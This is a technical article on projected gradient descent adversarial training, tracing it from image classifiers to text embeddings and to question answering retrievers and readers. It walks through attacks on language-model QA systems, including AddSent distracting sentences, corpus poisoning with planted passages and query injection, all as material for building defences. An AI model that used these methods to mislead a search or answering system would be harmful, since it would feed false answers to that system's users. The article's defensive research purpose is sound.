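# Projected gradient descent adversarial training for question answering models

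## How a defence for image classifiers came to be used on questions and answers

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training trains a neural network to keep giving correct outputs when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. At each training step, a search finds a small change to the input that raises the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. The usual weight update then trains the model to give the correct output despite the change. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers between 2013 and 2017, then applied it to text and later to question answering systems, which search a collection of documents for relevant text and extract an answer from it.

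The method had to change when it moved from images to text. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "rock" to "stone". The first researchers to get round this problem applied the change inside the model, to the vectors that represent words, and they said explicitly that this gave up the original purpose of defending against an attacker.

### Adversarial examples and the first defences

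In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda and fed it to the image classifier GoogLeNet. They moved every input value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label for it changed from "panda" to "gibbon", in the wording of the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Researchers call the change a perturbation, written δ, and the altered picture an adversarial example.

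*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". The paper searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. It solved this problem approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and succeeded on every sample tried. In one set of unrelated photographs, every altered image was classified as "ostrich". The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations around a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

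Some of these examples also fooled networks that had not been used to make them, including networks with different layers or different training images. The rate varied from 2% to 87% between pairs of Szegedy and colleagues' six MNIST models, but any such transfer means that an attacker may not need the target's weights. As a defence, they mixed adversarial examples into the training data. This brought one small network's error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights. The approach went little further because running L-BFGS inside a training loop was too slow.

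Goodfellow and colleagues removed the obstacle with a shortcut based on their explanation of why small perturbations can mislead a network. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average absolute value m. If every input with a positive weight is raised by a tiny amount ε and every input with a negative weight is lowered by ε, the total rises by ε × m × n. With many thousands of inputs, this rise can be large even though no single input has changed by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes once how the loss changes with each input value, keeps only the sign, and moves every value by ε in that direction. The number ε is the radius, the largest size a perturbation may have. In FGSM, it limits the change to each pixel.

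Because the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes little compute, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" could generate new adversarial examples against the current version of the network throughout training and give them half the weight in the loss. This training cut the network's error rate on FGSM-altered MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the gain came from choosing perturbations that increase the loss.

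One step is a crude search, though. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced it with many small ones, pulling any pixel that strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit after each step. This "basic iterative method" is PGD in all but name. (The title refers to another experiment: they printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong.)

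*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the existing defence, one-step adversarial training, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The defence worked against one-step attacks but gave little protection against an iterated one. At a radius of 8, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the training raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Under an iterated attack at the same radius, the adversarially trained network got 3.0% right, compared with 1.8% for the network without the training.

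They next tried training on iterated examples, and reported that it took a lot of computation, produced no robustness and reduced accuracy on ordinary images. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### The min-max objective

That is roughly where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took up the problem. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018, and most later work on PGD training starts from it. Instead of naming an attack and defending against it, they wrote down what a robust model would have to achieve:

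$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation in the formula is the attacker's problem. For a training input x with correct label y, it finds the perturbation δ, no larger than the radius ε, that makes the loss L highest. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses the model's weights θ to make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the data distribution 𝒟. FGSM attempts the inner problem in one step, and FGSM training treats the loss as linear in δ.

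The attraction is that a low enough worst-case loss on an input guarantees that no perturbation within the radius makes the model fail on it, including any that an attacker has yet to invent. But this guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks as δ varies, and a search that climbs uphill stops at whichever peak it reaches, which may not be the highest.

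Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks of the loss around images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the radius and recorded where each run ended. The peaks lay about as far apart as random points would, but their heights were almost the same, with no outliers. An attacker therefore gained very little by making 100,000 attempts instead of one, and the paper gave this as the reason for treating PGD as the standard attack. They conjectured that an adversary who uses only the gradient of the loss will not find a much worse perturbation than PGD finds. They compared this to cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against adversaries with limited computing power. Restricting the adversary to gradient methods seemed reasonable to them because practically everyone optimises neural networks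 with gradients.

This remains a conjecture. They acknowledged that isolated perturbations with higher loss could exist where gradient search does not reach them, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible perturbation. None of the other attacks they tried reduced accuracy below that bound. Under a variant of PGD with a different loss function, their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate, one percentage point higher than under PGD.

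The outer problem is to lower the worst-case loss, and it is not obvious that training on the perturbed input does this. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that it does when the loss is smooth and the perturbation truly maximizes it. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one network trained in three ways, at a radius of 8. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. The other two columns give robust accuracy, or accuracy under a stated attack.

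| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| With FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| With PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the FGSM-trained network did better on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, but failed on every image under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had seen this effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. A one-step perturbation computed from the true label is so regular that the network can learn to read the label from it, so it learns to recognise only that attack. The PGD-trained network lost about eight points of clean accuracy (a later section explains why) and gained real robustness, though Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". These figures are from 2017 and are included as history.

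The guess about larger models was at least partly right. A narrower version of the same network, also trained with PGD, reached only 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under attack. Very small networks trained with PGD on MNIST gave every image the same label.

### From pixels to words

All of this assumes that the input can be changed slightly. A computer stores a pixel as a number, and a slightly different number is still a valid pixel, but text can't be adjusted this way. In its rawest form, a word enters a model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the word's position and a 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.007 to each entry produces a vector that doesn't represent any word.

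A model's first operation, however, is to replace each word with its embedding, a learned vector of a few hundred numbers that can be changed slightly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, presented at ICLR in 2017, applied the perturbation to these embeddings. They computed one gradient step on the whole sequence of vectors and trained the classifier on the shifted vectors as well as the originals. Unlike pixels, embeddings are learned, so the model could make any perturbation of fixed size negligible by learning very large embeddings. They prevented this by normalizing the embeddings to a standard scale.

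A shifted embedding usually doesn't match any word, and an attacker who types text into a system presumably cannot change the embeddings directly. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", to make it generalise better to ordinary text, and no longer as a defence.

Adversarial training worked as regularisation. On IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations of the embeddings cut it only to 7.20%. It also changed the embeddings themselves. A language model tends to give "good" and "bad" similar vectors because the two words fit the same places in a sentence, and "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" before adversarial training and the nineteenth afterwards. Training pushed the two words apart because a small shift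 that turned "good" into "bad" would lead the model to mislabel the review. These results do not show whether the classifier would survive an attack, and Miyato and colleagues did not claim that it would. They did name question answering among the tasks worth trying next.

Miyato's group took a single step per example. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied the multi-step search to the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained language models, and tested it on question answering among other tasks. One test set, ARC, contains multiple-choice science questions from school exams, such as which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (its lustre). Like Miyato's group, they wanted to improve generalisation. They also avoided changing actual words because no automatic method could reliably swap a word without changing the correct answer. If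 "lustre" were replaced with "hardness", for example, the option marked correct would be wrong, and training on it would teach the model an error.

Zhu and colleagues add that an attacker who works on embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, since embeddings can take values that no text produces. This holds only if the attack's radius is large enough to include the text edits. Replacing one word with another moves its vector all the way to the other word's vector, which may lie well outside a small radius. An embedding attack may therefore cover every direction within its radius without reaching any edit that a person could type.

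The objective needs little change for a model that reads a passage and answers questions about it. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021) replaced the image x with the word vectors of the passage and the question, and kept the rest. They also pointed out that the standard method perturbs each occurrence of a word separately, as if it were another pixel, even though the occurrences share a meaning. In one of their examples, the question is "An igneous rock is a rock that crystallizes from what?" and the word "rock" recurs throughout the passage. The method also ignores the word's different roles in the question, where it helps specify what to look for, and in the passage, where the answer lies.

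### The parts of a question answering system

A reader, the model that takes a question and a passage and gives the answer, usually works with a retriever, which finds candidate documents. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple system of this kind called DrQA. Given the question of how many provinces the Ottoman Empire contained in the 17th century, DrQA's retriever picks five articles from about five million in the English Wikipedia. Its reader gives each word in their paragraphs one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, then returns the stretch of text with the best combination, in this case the correct answer, "32".

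The retriever limits how well every later stage can do. For 77.8% of questions from SQuAD, a standard collection built from Wikipedia paragraphs, the text of the answer appeared somewhere in the five articles DrQA retrieved. A more robust reader would not have helped with the other 22.2%.

DrQA's retriever matches words and word pairs by weighted counts. Adversarial training cannot be applied to it because it has no embeddings to perturb and no learned weights to update. Dense retrievers have both. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes them as representing the question and every passage as one vector each, then ranking the passages by the angle between the vectors. Many systems add a reranker, which rescores each passage the retriever found by processing it together with the question. This is slower because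 the system cannot compute anything about a passage before it has the question, so reranking is practical only for a short list.

Tamber and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet studied PGD for the robustness of dense retrievers or rerankers; the closest earlier work on retrieval had used FGSM, and had used it to improve search results rather than for defence. Their paper returned to defence, the purpose that Miyato's group had set aside. They trained with perturbed embeddings and then tested against attackers who edit actual text.

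Some question answering systems also take images. *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026) describes one for documents that contain figures and tables. Its reader works mostly on text, but it can send one figure or table at a time, with a single question, to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and returns a short answer. A perturbation could therefore be added to the text embeddings or, as with the panda, directly to the pixels of a chart.

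### The measures

Four scores recur in this work. Two of them grade a model's answer against a reference answer. Exact match gives full credit when the two strings agree and none otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted words that are in the reference, and recall, the share of reference words that are in the prediction. If the reference is "32" and the model returns "32 provinces", exact match is 0, precision is one half, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.67. Multiple-choice sets such as ARC are scored instead by the share of questions answered correctly.

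Retrievers and rerankers produce an ordered list, so their score has to depend on position. They are usually scored with nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each relevant passage in the top ten adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the total for a perfect ordering. With a single relevant passage, the score is 1.0 if it ranks first, 0.5 if third, about 0.29 if tenth, and 0 if lower. An attack that pushes the relevant passage from first place to third therefore halves the score, even though a reader given all ten passages would still receive it.

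Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail in some defined way. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If the attack never corrected a mistake by accident, the CIFAR-10 table implies that 20-step PGD caused errors on about 96% of the images that the ordinary network had classified correctly, and on about 48% of those that the PGD-trained network had classified correctly.

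In retrieval, a 30% attack success rate can describe quite different systems, depending on how success is defined. When Tamber and colleagues edit the words of an irrelevant passage, they count a success only if the passage rises to first place. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, they count any increase in its score, because irrelevant text should not make a passage look more relevant.

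## Deciding what the system must withstand, and whether PGD training fits

Before choosing a defence, a designer needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. In Mądry and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε and knows all the weights. A question answering system needs a more detailed threat model because its input comes from several people. A user types the question, strangers write the documents, and someone else may have made the pictures in them.

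### Five disturbances

| Disturbance | Who makes the change | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and rewording | Ordinary users, usually by accident | The retriever, and sometimes the reader |
| A distracting sentence added to a passage | Anyone who can edit the source document | The reader |
| A whole passage planted in the search collection | Anyone who can publish in the collection | The retriever and the reranker |
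| Unrelated text, or the question itself, inserted into a passage | Whoever controls that page | The retriever and the reranker |
| An altered image | Whoever supplies the image | The model that reads or retrieves images |

Typos and rewording occur even without an attacker. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers built on large language models, which now lead the main retrieval benchmarks. These handled misspelled questions better than older BERT-style retrievers, but synonyms still caused problems across the model families.

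Small changes to spelling can also lower a question answering model's performance. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced a quarter of a passage's characters with Unicode characters that look identical to a person. This lowered performance more than replacing words or paraphrasing sentences, because one swapped character gives the model a completely different word.

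Corpus poisoning means planting passages in the collection a system searches. *Led to Mislead* (2026) separates two aims of attacks on search: making the results worse in general, and pushing one chosen document up the ranking for one query. Even a reader that works perfectly may then return a false answer, because the passage it reads is false. The attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the retriever. Li and colleagues found that passages optimised against one retriever mostly failed against another that the attacker could not access.

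Someone who already has a page in the collection can edit it instead. Besides the unrelated sentences already mentioned, Tamber and colleagues test query injection. This crude method copies the question into an irrelevant passage, since no other text would match the question better.

Attackers can mislead a question answering system by altering images and video as well as words, according to *From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024), a review of 33 studies of adversarial examples for question answering.

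### AddSent and AddOneSent

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the distracting sentence as a test for question answering models. In one example, a paragraph from an article on Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, BiDAF, a strong model at the time, correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the paragraph, BiDAF's answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

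Their procedure for writing such sentences, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have nearby vectors.
2. It takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, on which "Jeff Dean" stands in for every person.
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
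4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

This leaves up to five sentences for each question. The AddSent score uses whichever one produces the model's worst answer, so the attacker must be able to query the model. AddOneSent uses one at random and needs no access to the model.

AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published readers from 75.4 to 36.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The same readers averaged 46.6 on AddOneSent. People lost only 3.4 points on AddOneSent, so the added sentences had not made the questions much harder for humans. These figures are from 2017, before BERT, but the weakness persisted in later models. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, which preceded their work on virtual embeddings, measured BERT at 91.4 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 61.0 on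 AddSent.

### What the radius contains

PGD training on embeddings covers a small ball around each word vector, and at the usual radii that ball may not contain a second word. Yang and colleagues (2019), who took one gradient step per example, limited the perturbation to 1% of the size of all the input's embeddings taken together. If an input has 400 word vectors of equal length and the whole perturbation falls on one of them, that vector moves by 0.01 × √400 = 0.2 times its length.

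Substituting a real word moves the vector much further. *Are you tough enough?* (Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek, 2018) reports that "up" and "down" are nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. If the two vectors have equal length, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.85), or about 0.55 of that length, which is nearly three times as far as the search could reach. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues used BERT's embeddings, not GloVe's.

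A larger radius would reach other words, but often the wrong ones, because opposites such as "up" and "down" tend to have similar vectors. Miyato and colleagues found this with "good" and "bad". When Rychalska and colleagues replaced the most important word of each SQuAD question with its nearest neighbour, 37% of the new questions contained an antonym or some other severe change of meaning. PGD training at that radius would teach a reader to keep giving the old answer to a question whose meaning has changed. All three readers that Rychalska and colleagues tested already kept the correct answer more often after a swap to the nearest neighbour than after a swap to a true synonym (69% against 64% for DrQA).

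An added sentence lies outside the ball at any radius. A passage of 150 words is a list of 150 vectors. δ can move each vector but cannot add any, so it cannot produce the list of 160 that results from ten more words. Inserted text falls outside for the same reason, and a planted passage does too because it adds a new item to the collection rather than shifting an existing one. A typo may also fall outside, because models like BERT split unfamiliar words into pieces and a misspelling can change the number of pieces. Only an altered image fits well, provided the attacker changes the pixels slightly rather than, for example, pasting a false label onto a chart.

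Jia and Liang also pointed out that image attacks and distracting sentences exploit opposite faults. An image classifier is oversensitive because its output changes even when the picture's meaning doesn't. A question answering model is overstable because it treats sentences with different meanings as equivalent, such as one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. PGD training addresses oversensitivity by teaching a model to keep its output steady when the input changes. To resist AddSent, a model has to learn that changing one name can make a sentence irrelevant.

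### Why robustness might still carry over

PGD training may still help against edits to text, despite the mismatch. A distractor works when the fake answer scores higher than the true one. If training widens the margin between the two scores inside the ball, some of that margin may persist outside it. Adversarial training can also improve reading comprehension in general, which helps with or without a distractor. Yang and colleagues found in 2019 that their method gained 2.2 F1 points on the SQuAD 2.0 questions and passages with the most rare words and 0.9 on those with the fewest. They suggested that perturbing the embeddings refines the vectors of words that rarely appear in training.

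On AddSent itself, their best BERT model scored 63.5, compared with 61.0 for ordinary BERT. The model combined adversarial training with a related method that also learns from unlabelled questions. Its score on ordinary questions also rose, from 91.4 to 92.4, so the gap between the two tests narrowed only from 30.4 points to 28.9. They attributed most of the AddSent gain to better general reading rather than resistance to distractors. Their adversarial training used only one step. A later section gives AddSent scores for models trained with PGD.

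The most direct comparison of PGD with training on altered text comes from a different task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of BERT in several ways and then ran four attacks that replace words. The table gives some of their results on IMDB reviews.

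| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, average of four | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 63.8% | 79 min |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.8% | 66.2% | 158 min |
| Replaced words, searched for during training (A2T-MLM) | 92.7% | 49.2% | 1,494 min |
| Reviews translated to another language and back | 93.4% | 41.6% | 211 min |

PGD training gave the best clean accuracy but no protection on average. It lowered the success rate of A2T, an attack that uses the gradient to choose a word and then substitutes a close synonym, from 59.5% to 43.0%. But against TextFooler, which picks words by deleting them and watching the output, the rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. Some robustness seems to carry over to attacks that replace words, but not to all of them. The radius was very small, at 0.003, and Altinisik and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method did better with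 no limit on the perturbation. On a second set of film reviews, all the differences in average attack success were smaller.

Tamber and colleagues report that text inserted into passages exploits failures that PGD training does not cover well. Their measurements are in the section on retrievers.

### Training on altered text

The obvious alternative is to train on the edits themselves. Jia and Liang tried this in their original paper. They generated a distractor for each SQuAD training question, skipping the crowdworkers to save money, and retrained BiDAF on the old and new examples. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell by 0.7 points.

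They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaced "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names as answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both clues in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. These examples made up 20% of the training data for a later version of BiDAF. The table gives that model's F1 scores.

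| Training data | Ordinary questions | AddSent | Distractor at a random place | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model relied mainly on position to identify distractors. When Wang and Bansal always put the training distractor last, the model scored 79.5 on AddSent but 52.0 on distractors at the start. Varying the position but keeping the fixed list of fake answers lowered the score on the test with new names by only about three points. They recovered most of the lost accuracy on ordinary questions by marking each word in the passage or question that had a synonym or antonym in the other. The marks made little difference without the adversarial examples, presumably because ignoring them rarely causes errors on ordinary SQuAD.

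This large gain far exceeded anything embedding perturbations had achieved on AddSent by 2018. But all the tests belong to the AddSent family. They show that the model no longer depends on the distractor's position or the name it contains. They don't measure how it would handle a typo or a planted passage.

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (January 2026), Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh asked how much of the training data should be adversarial. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model, on five mixtures of SQuAD and AddSent. The scores are for exact match.

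| Share of AddSent examples | AddSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 66.6% | 62.9% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 45.6% | 44.9% |

A share of 20% gave the best AddSent score but lowered the score on ordinary questions by 15 points. With ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, the same share raised the AddSent score from 68.9% to 88.4% and the ordinary SQuAD score from 85.5% to 90.0%. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh concluded that the small model lacked the capacity to learn both tasks and that the trade-off disappears with a larger model.

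That conclusion needs better evidence. The paper is a university course project, and some of its tables are inconsistent with each other. It doesn't state where the 10,570 SQuAD examples in its training set came from. SQuAD's training set has about 88,000 examples, whereas its development set, on which Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh measured ordinary accuracy, has 10,570. If they trained on those development questions, the scores for ELECTRA-base are too high. The collapse above 20% is also hard to interpret. If the number of AddSent examples was fixed, a larger share of them meant a smaller training set, which could by itself explain part of the fall. They also tested only on AddSent, without moving the added sentence or changing the fake answers, so the model may have learned the same shortcuts as Jia and Liang's.

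Retrievers can also learn from altered text. *RAGuard* (2026) describes one trained on sets that each contain a question, a relevant passage and an irrelevant or poisoned passage, with poisoned text in 30% of the sets. In a warning similar to Jia and Liang's, the paper notes that the retriever may partly memorise which documents are correct for its training questions and be less reliable on new ones.

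### Choosing between them

Training on altered text is the better choice when the designer can name the attack and a program can produce it. A company whose model reads pages that outsiders can edit should expect distracting sentences, and AddSentDiverse protects against them far better than any embedding method described so far. The training examples must vary in every way that an attacker could freely vary the attack, and the test should include a variant that was not used in training. Training on altered text also suits attacks that use look-alike characters. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced errors whether they altered half or all of the training passages.

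In the same experiment, training on replaced words or paraphrases had no significant effect, and people judged that the passage kept its meaning in only 65% of cases for replaced words and 83% for paraphrases. Because such changes can alter the meaning, Zhu and colleagues left the words themselves unchanged. PGD avoids most of this problem as long as the radius is too small to reach another word. It also recomputes its perturbations against the current weights with about twice the computation of ordinary training, whereas searching for new word replacements took about nineteen times as long in Altinisik and colleagues' comparison.

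PGD is therefore the natural choice for small changes to images. It also needs few resources for text, where it suits designers who mainly want better accuracy on ordinary questions. A designer who cannot retrain the retriever has a third option against planted passages. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) makes small random changes to each question-passage pair and reranks the results using signs of instability in the retriever's gradients. A designer who can retrain may be able to combine PGD with altered text, since each adds its own term to the loss. Tamber and colleagues train on both, perturbing every embedding in a batch and making one randomly chosen kind of edit to each passage.

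## Computing the perturbation and updating the model

PGD training alternates between the two halves of the min-max objective, searching for δ with the weights fixed and then updating the weights with δ fixed. Both halves use a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass runs an input through the model and computes the loss. The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight or each entry of an embedding.

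### The algorithm

For a model that reads a question and a passage, training on one batch takes seven steps:

1. The model looks up the embedding of every word piece. Together, the embeddings form a matrix X with one row per piece.
2. The training program creates a matrix δ of the same shape and fills it with small random numbers.
3. A forward and a backward pass on X + δ produce g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
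4. The program moves δ by a distance α, the step size, in the direction in which the loss rises.
5. If δ is now larger than the radius ε allows, the program projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation inside the limit.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has done them K times.
7. A final forward and backward pass on X + δ produces the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the program updates the weights as in ordinary training.

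Steps 4 and 5 depend on the norm, the measure of a perturbation's size. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (For a matrix, the same quantity goes by the name of Frobenius norm.) With this norm, the step and the projection Π are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad \Pi(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

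Dividing the gradient g by its own length gives every step the same length α, however steep the loss is. If the perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, the projection shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

The L∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, ignoring its sign. Here the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

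Each step moves every entry of δ up or down by α, then clips it to the range [−ε, ε]. A single step from δ = 0 with α = ε is FGSM.

In pseudocode, with τ for the learning rate, plain PGD training with the L2 norm looks like this:

```
for each batch (text, answer):
    X = embeddings of text
    δ = random start within radius ε
    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of loss(X + δ, answer) with respect to δ
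        δ = project(δ + α · g / ‖g‖, ε)
    G = gradient of loss(X + δ, answer) with respect to weights θ
    θ = θ − τ · G
```

The search for δ uses the current weights, so δ depends on them. Computing the full derivative in the last two lines would therefore require differentiating through the whole search. Miyato and colleagues avoided this by treating the weights in the search as constants.

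Zhu and colleagues initialize δ randomly by drawing each entry uniformly between −ε and ε and dividing by the square root of the number of entries. The resulting δ has a norm of about 0.58ε, whatever the length of the text. It has little effect on the loss, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Miyato and colleagues gave this as the reason training on random noise helps much less than training on adversarial perturbations.

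### A worked example

Suppose the input is a single embedding with two entries, x = (1.0, 0.5), and the model multiplies them by the weights w = (2, −1) and adds the results. The score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. A positive score means a positive answer, which is correct here. For a positive label, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.201 here. The L2 radius is 0.3, the step size is 0.2, K is 2, and δ starts at zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

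The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is −w / (1 + e^score), which equals (−0.365, 0.182). Dividing it by its length of 0.408 gives the direction (−0.894, 0.447), and a step of 0.2 in that direction produces the first δ in the table.

| Stage | δ | Length of δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| After the first step | (−0.179, 0.089) | 0.2 | 1.053 | 0.299 |
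| After the second step | (−0.358, 0.179) | 0.4 | 0.606 | 0.436 |
| After projection | (−0.268, 0.134) | 0.3 | 0.829 | 0.362 |

The second step takes δ to a length of 0.4, outside the radius of 0.3, so the projection multiplies it by 0.3/0.4. The search ends with a score of 0.829 and a loss of 0.362. The model still gives the right answer, but less confidently.

The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the shifted input (0.732, 0.634). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (2.022, −0.981), and the loss at the shifted input falls from 0.362 to 0.354. The next time this example comes up, the program searches for a perturbation again, using the new weights.

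With the L∞ norm and the same radius, δ would end at (−0.3, 0.3), the score at 0.6 and the loss at 0.437. The attack is stronger because the L∞ region is a square whose corners lie 0.424 from the centre.

### Why one step is not enough for a neural network

In the worked example, a single step of length 0.3 would have found the same δ, because the gradient always points along −w. The gradient's size changes as the score falls, but normalisation removes this effect. The worst score within the radius is therefore exactly w·x − ε‖w‖, so adversarial training of a linear model amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

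In a neural network, the direction in which the loss rises fastest changes as δ changes. A single long step follows the gradient at the starting point, which may soon stop pointing uphill, whereas several short steps can change direction because the gradient is recomputed at each one. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image as the radius grew, and some pointed partly against it. The loss rose steadily over the first steps and then levelled off, so a search needs several steps but not hundreds.

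Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller version of the Mądry group's image restart experiment on text. They started PGD from 100 random points around inputs to RoBERTa, within a radius of 1% of the norm of the whole embedding matrix, and the runs converged to almost the same loss. This suggests that gradient search works about as reliably on embeddings as on pixels, at least within a region this small.

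A low K also affects the trained model. Zhu and colleagues cite work on images in which PGD training with few steps left the loss surface so sharply curved around the training inputs that a stronger attack fooled the model. Single-step training also fails in another way, which the section on testing covers.

### Choosing the settings

The norm determines how the change spreads over a text. An L2 search puts most of δ on the word pieces with the largest gradients, perhaps a few words in a long passage. An L∞ search pushes every entry of every embedding towards the limit. For images, the L∞ limit keeps any pixel from changing visibly. Embeddings have no such visible scale, and researchers have used both norms. Zhu and colleagues used L2. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used L∞, as did *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced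 ALUM.

Radii under the two norms cannot be compared directly. SMART and ALUM both let each entry change by up to 0.00001. For a text of 512 word pieces with 1,024 numbers each, the whole perturbation can then have an L2 length of up to √(512 × 1,024) × 0.00001, or about 0.007. Zhu and colleagues used L2 radii from 0.15 to 0.6 on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, and even the smallest of these radii is about 20 times that length.

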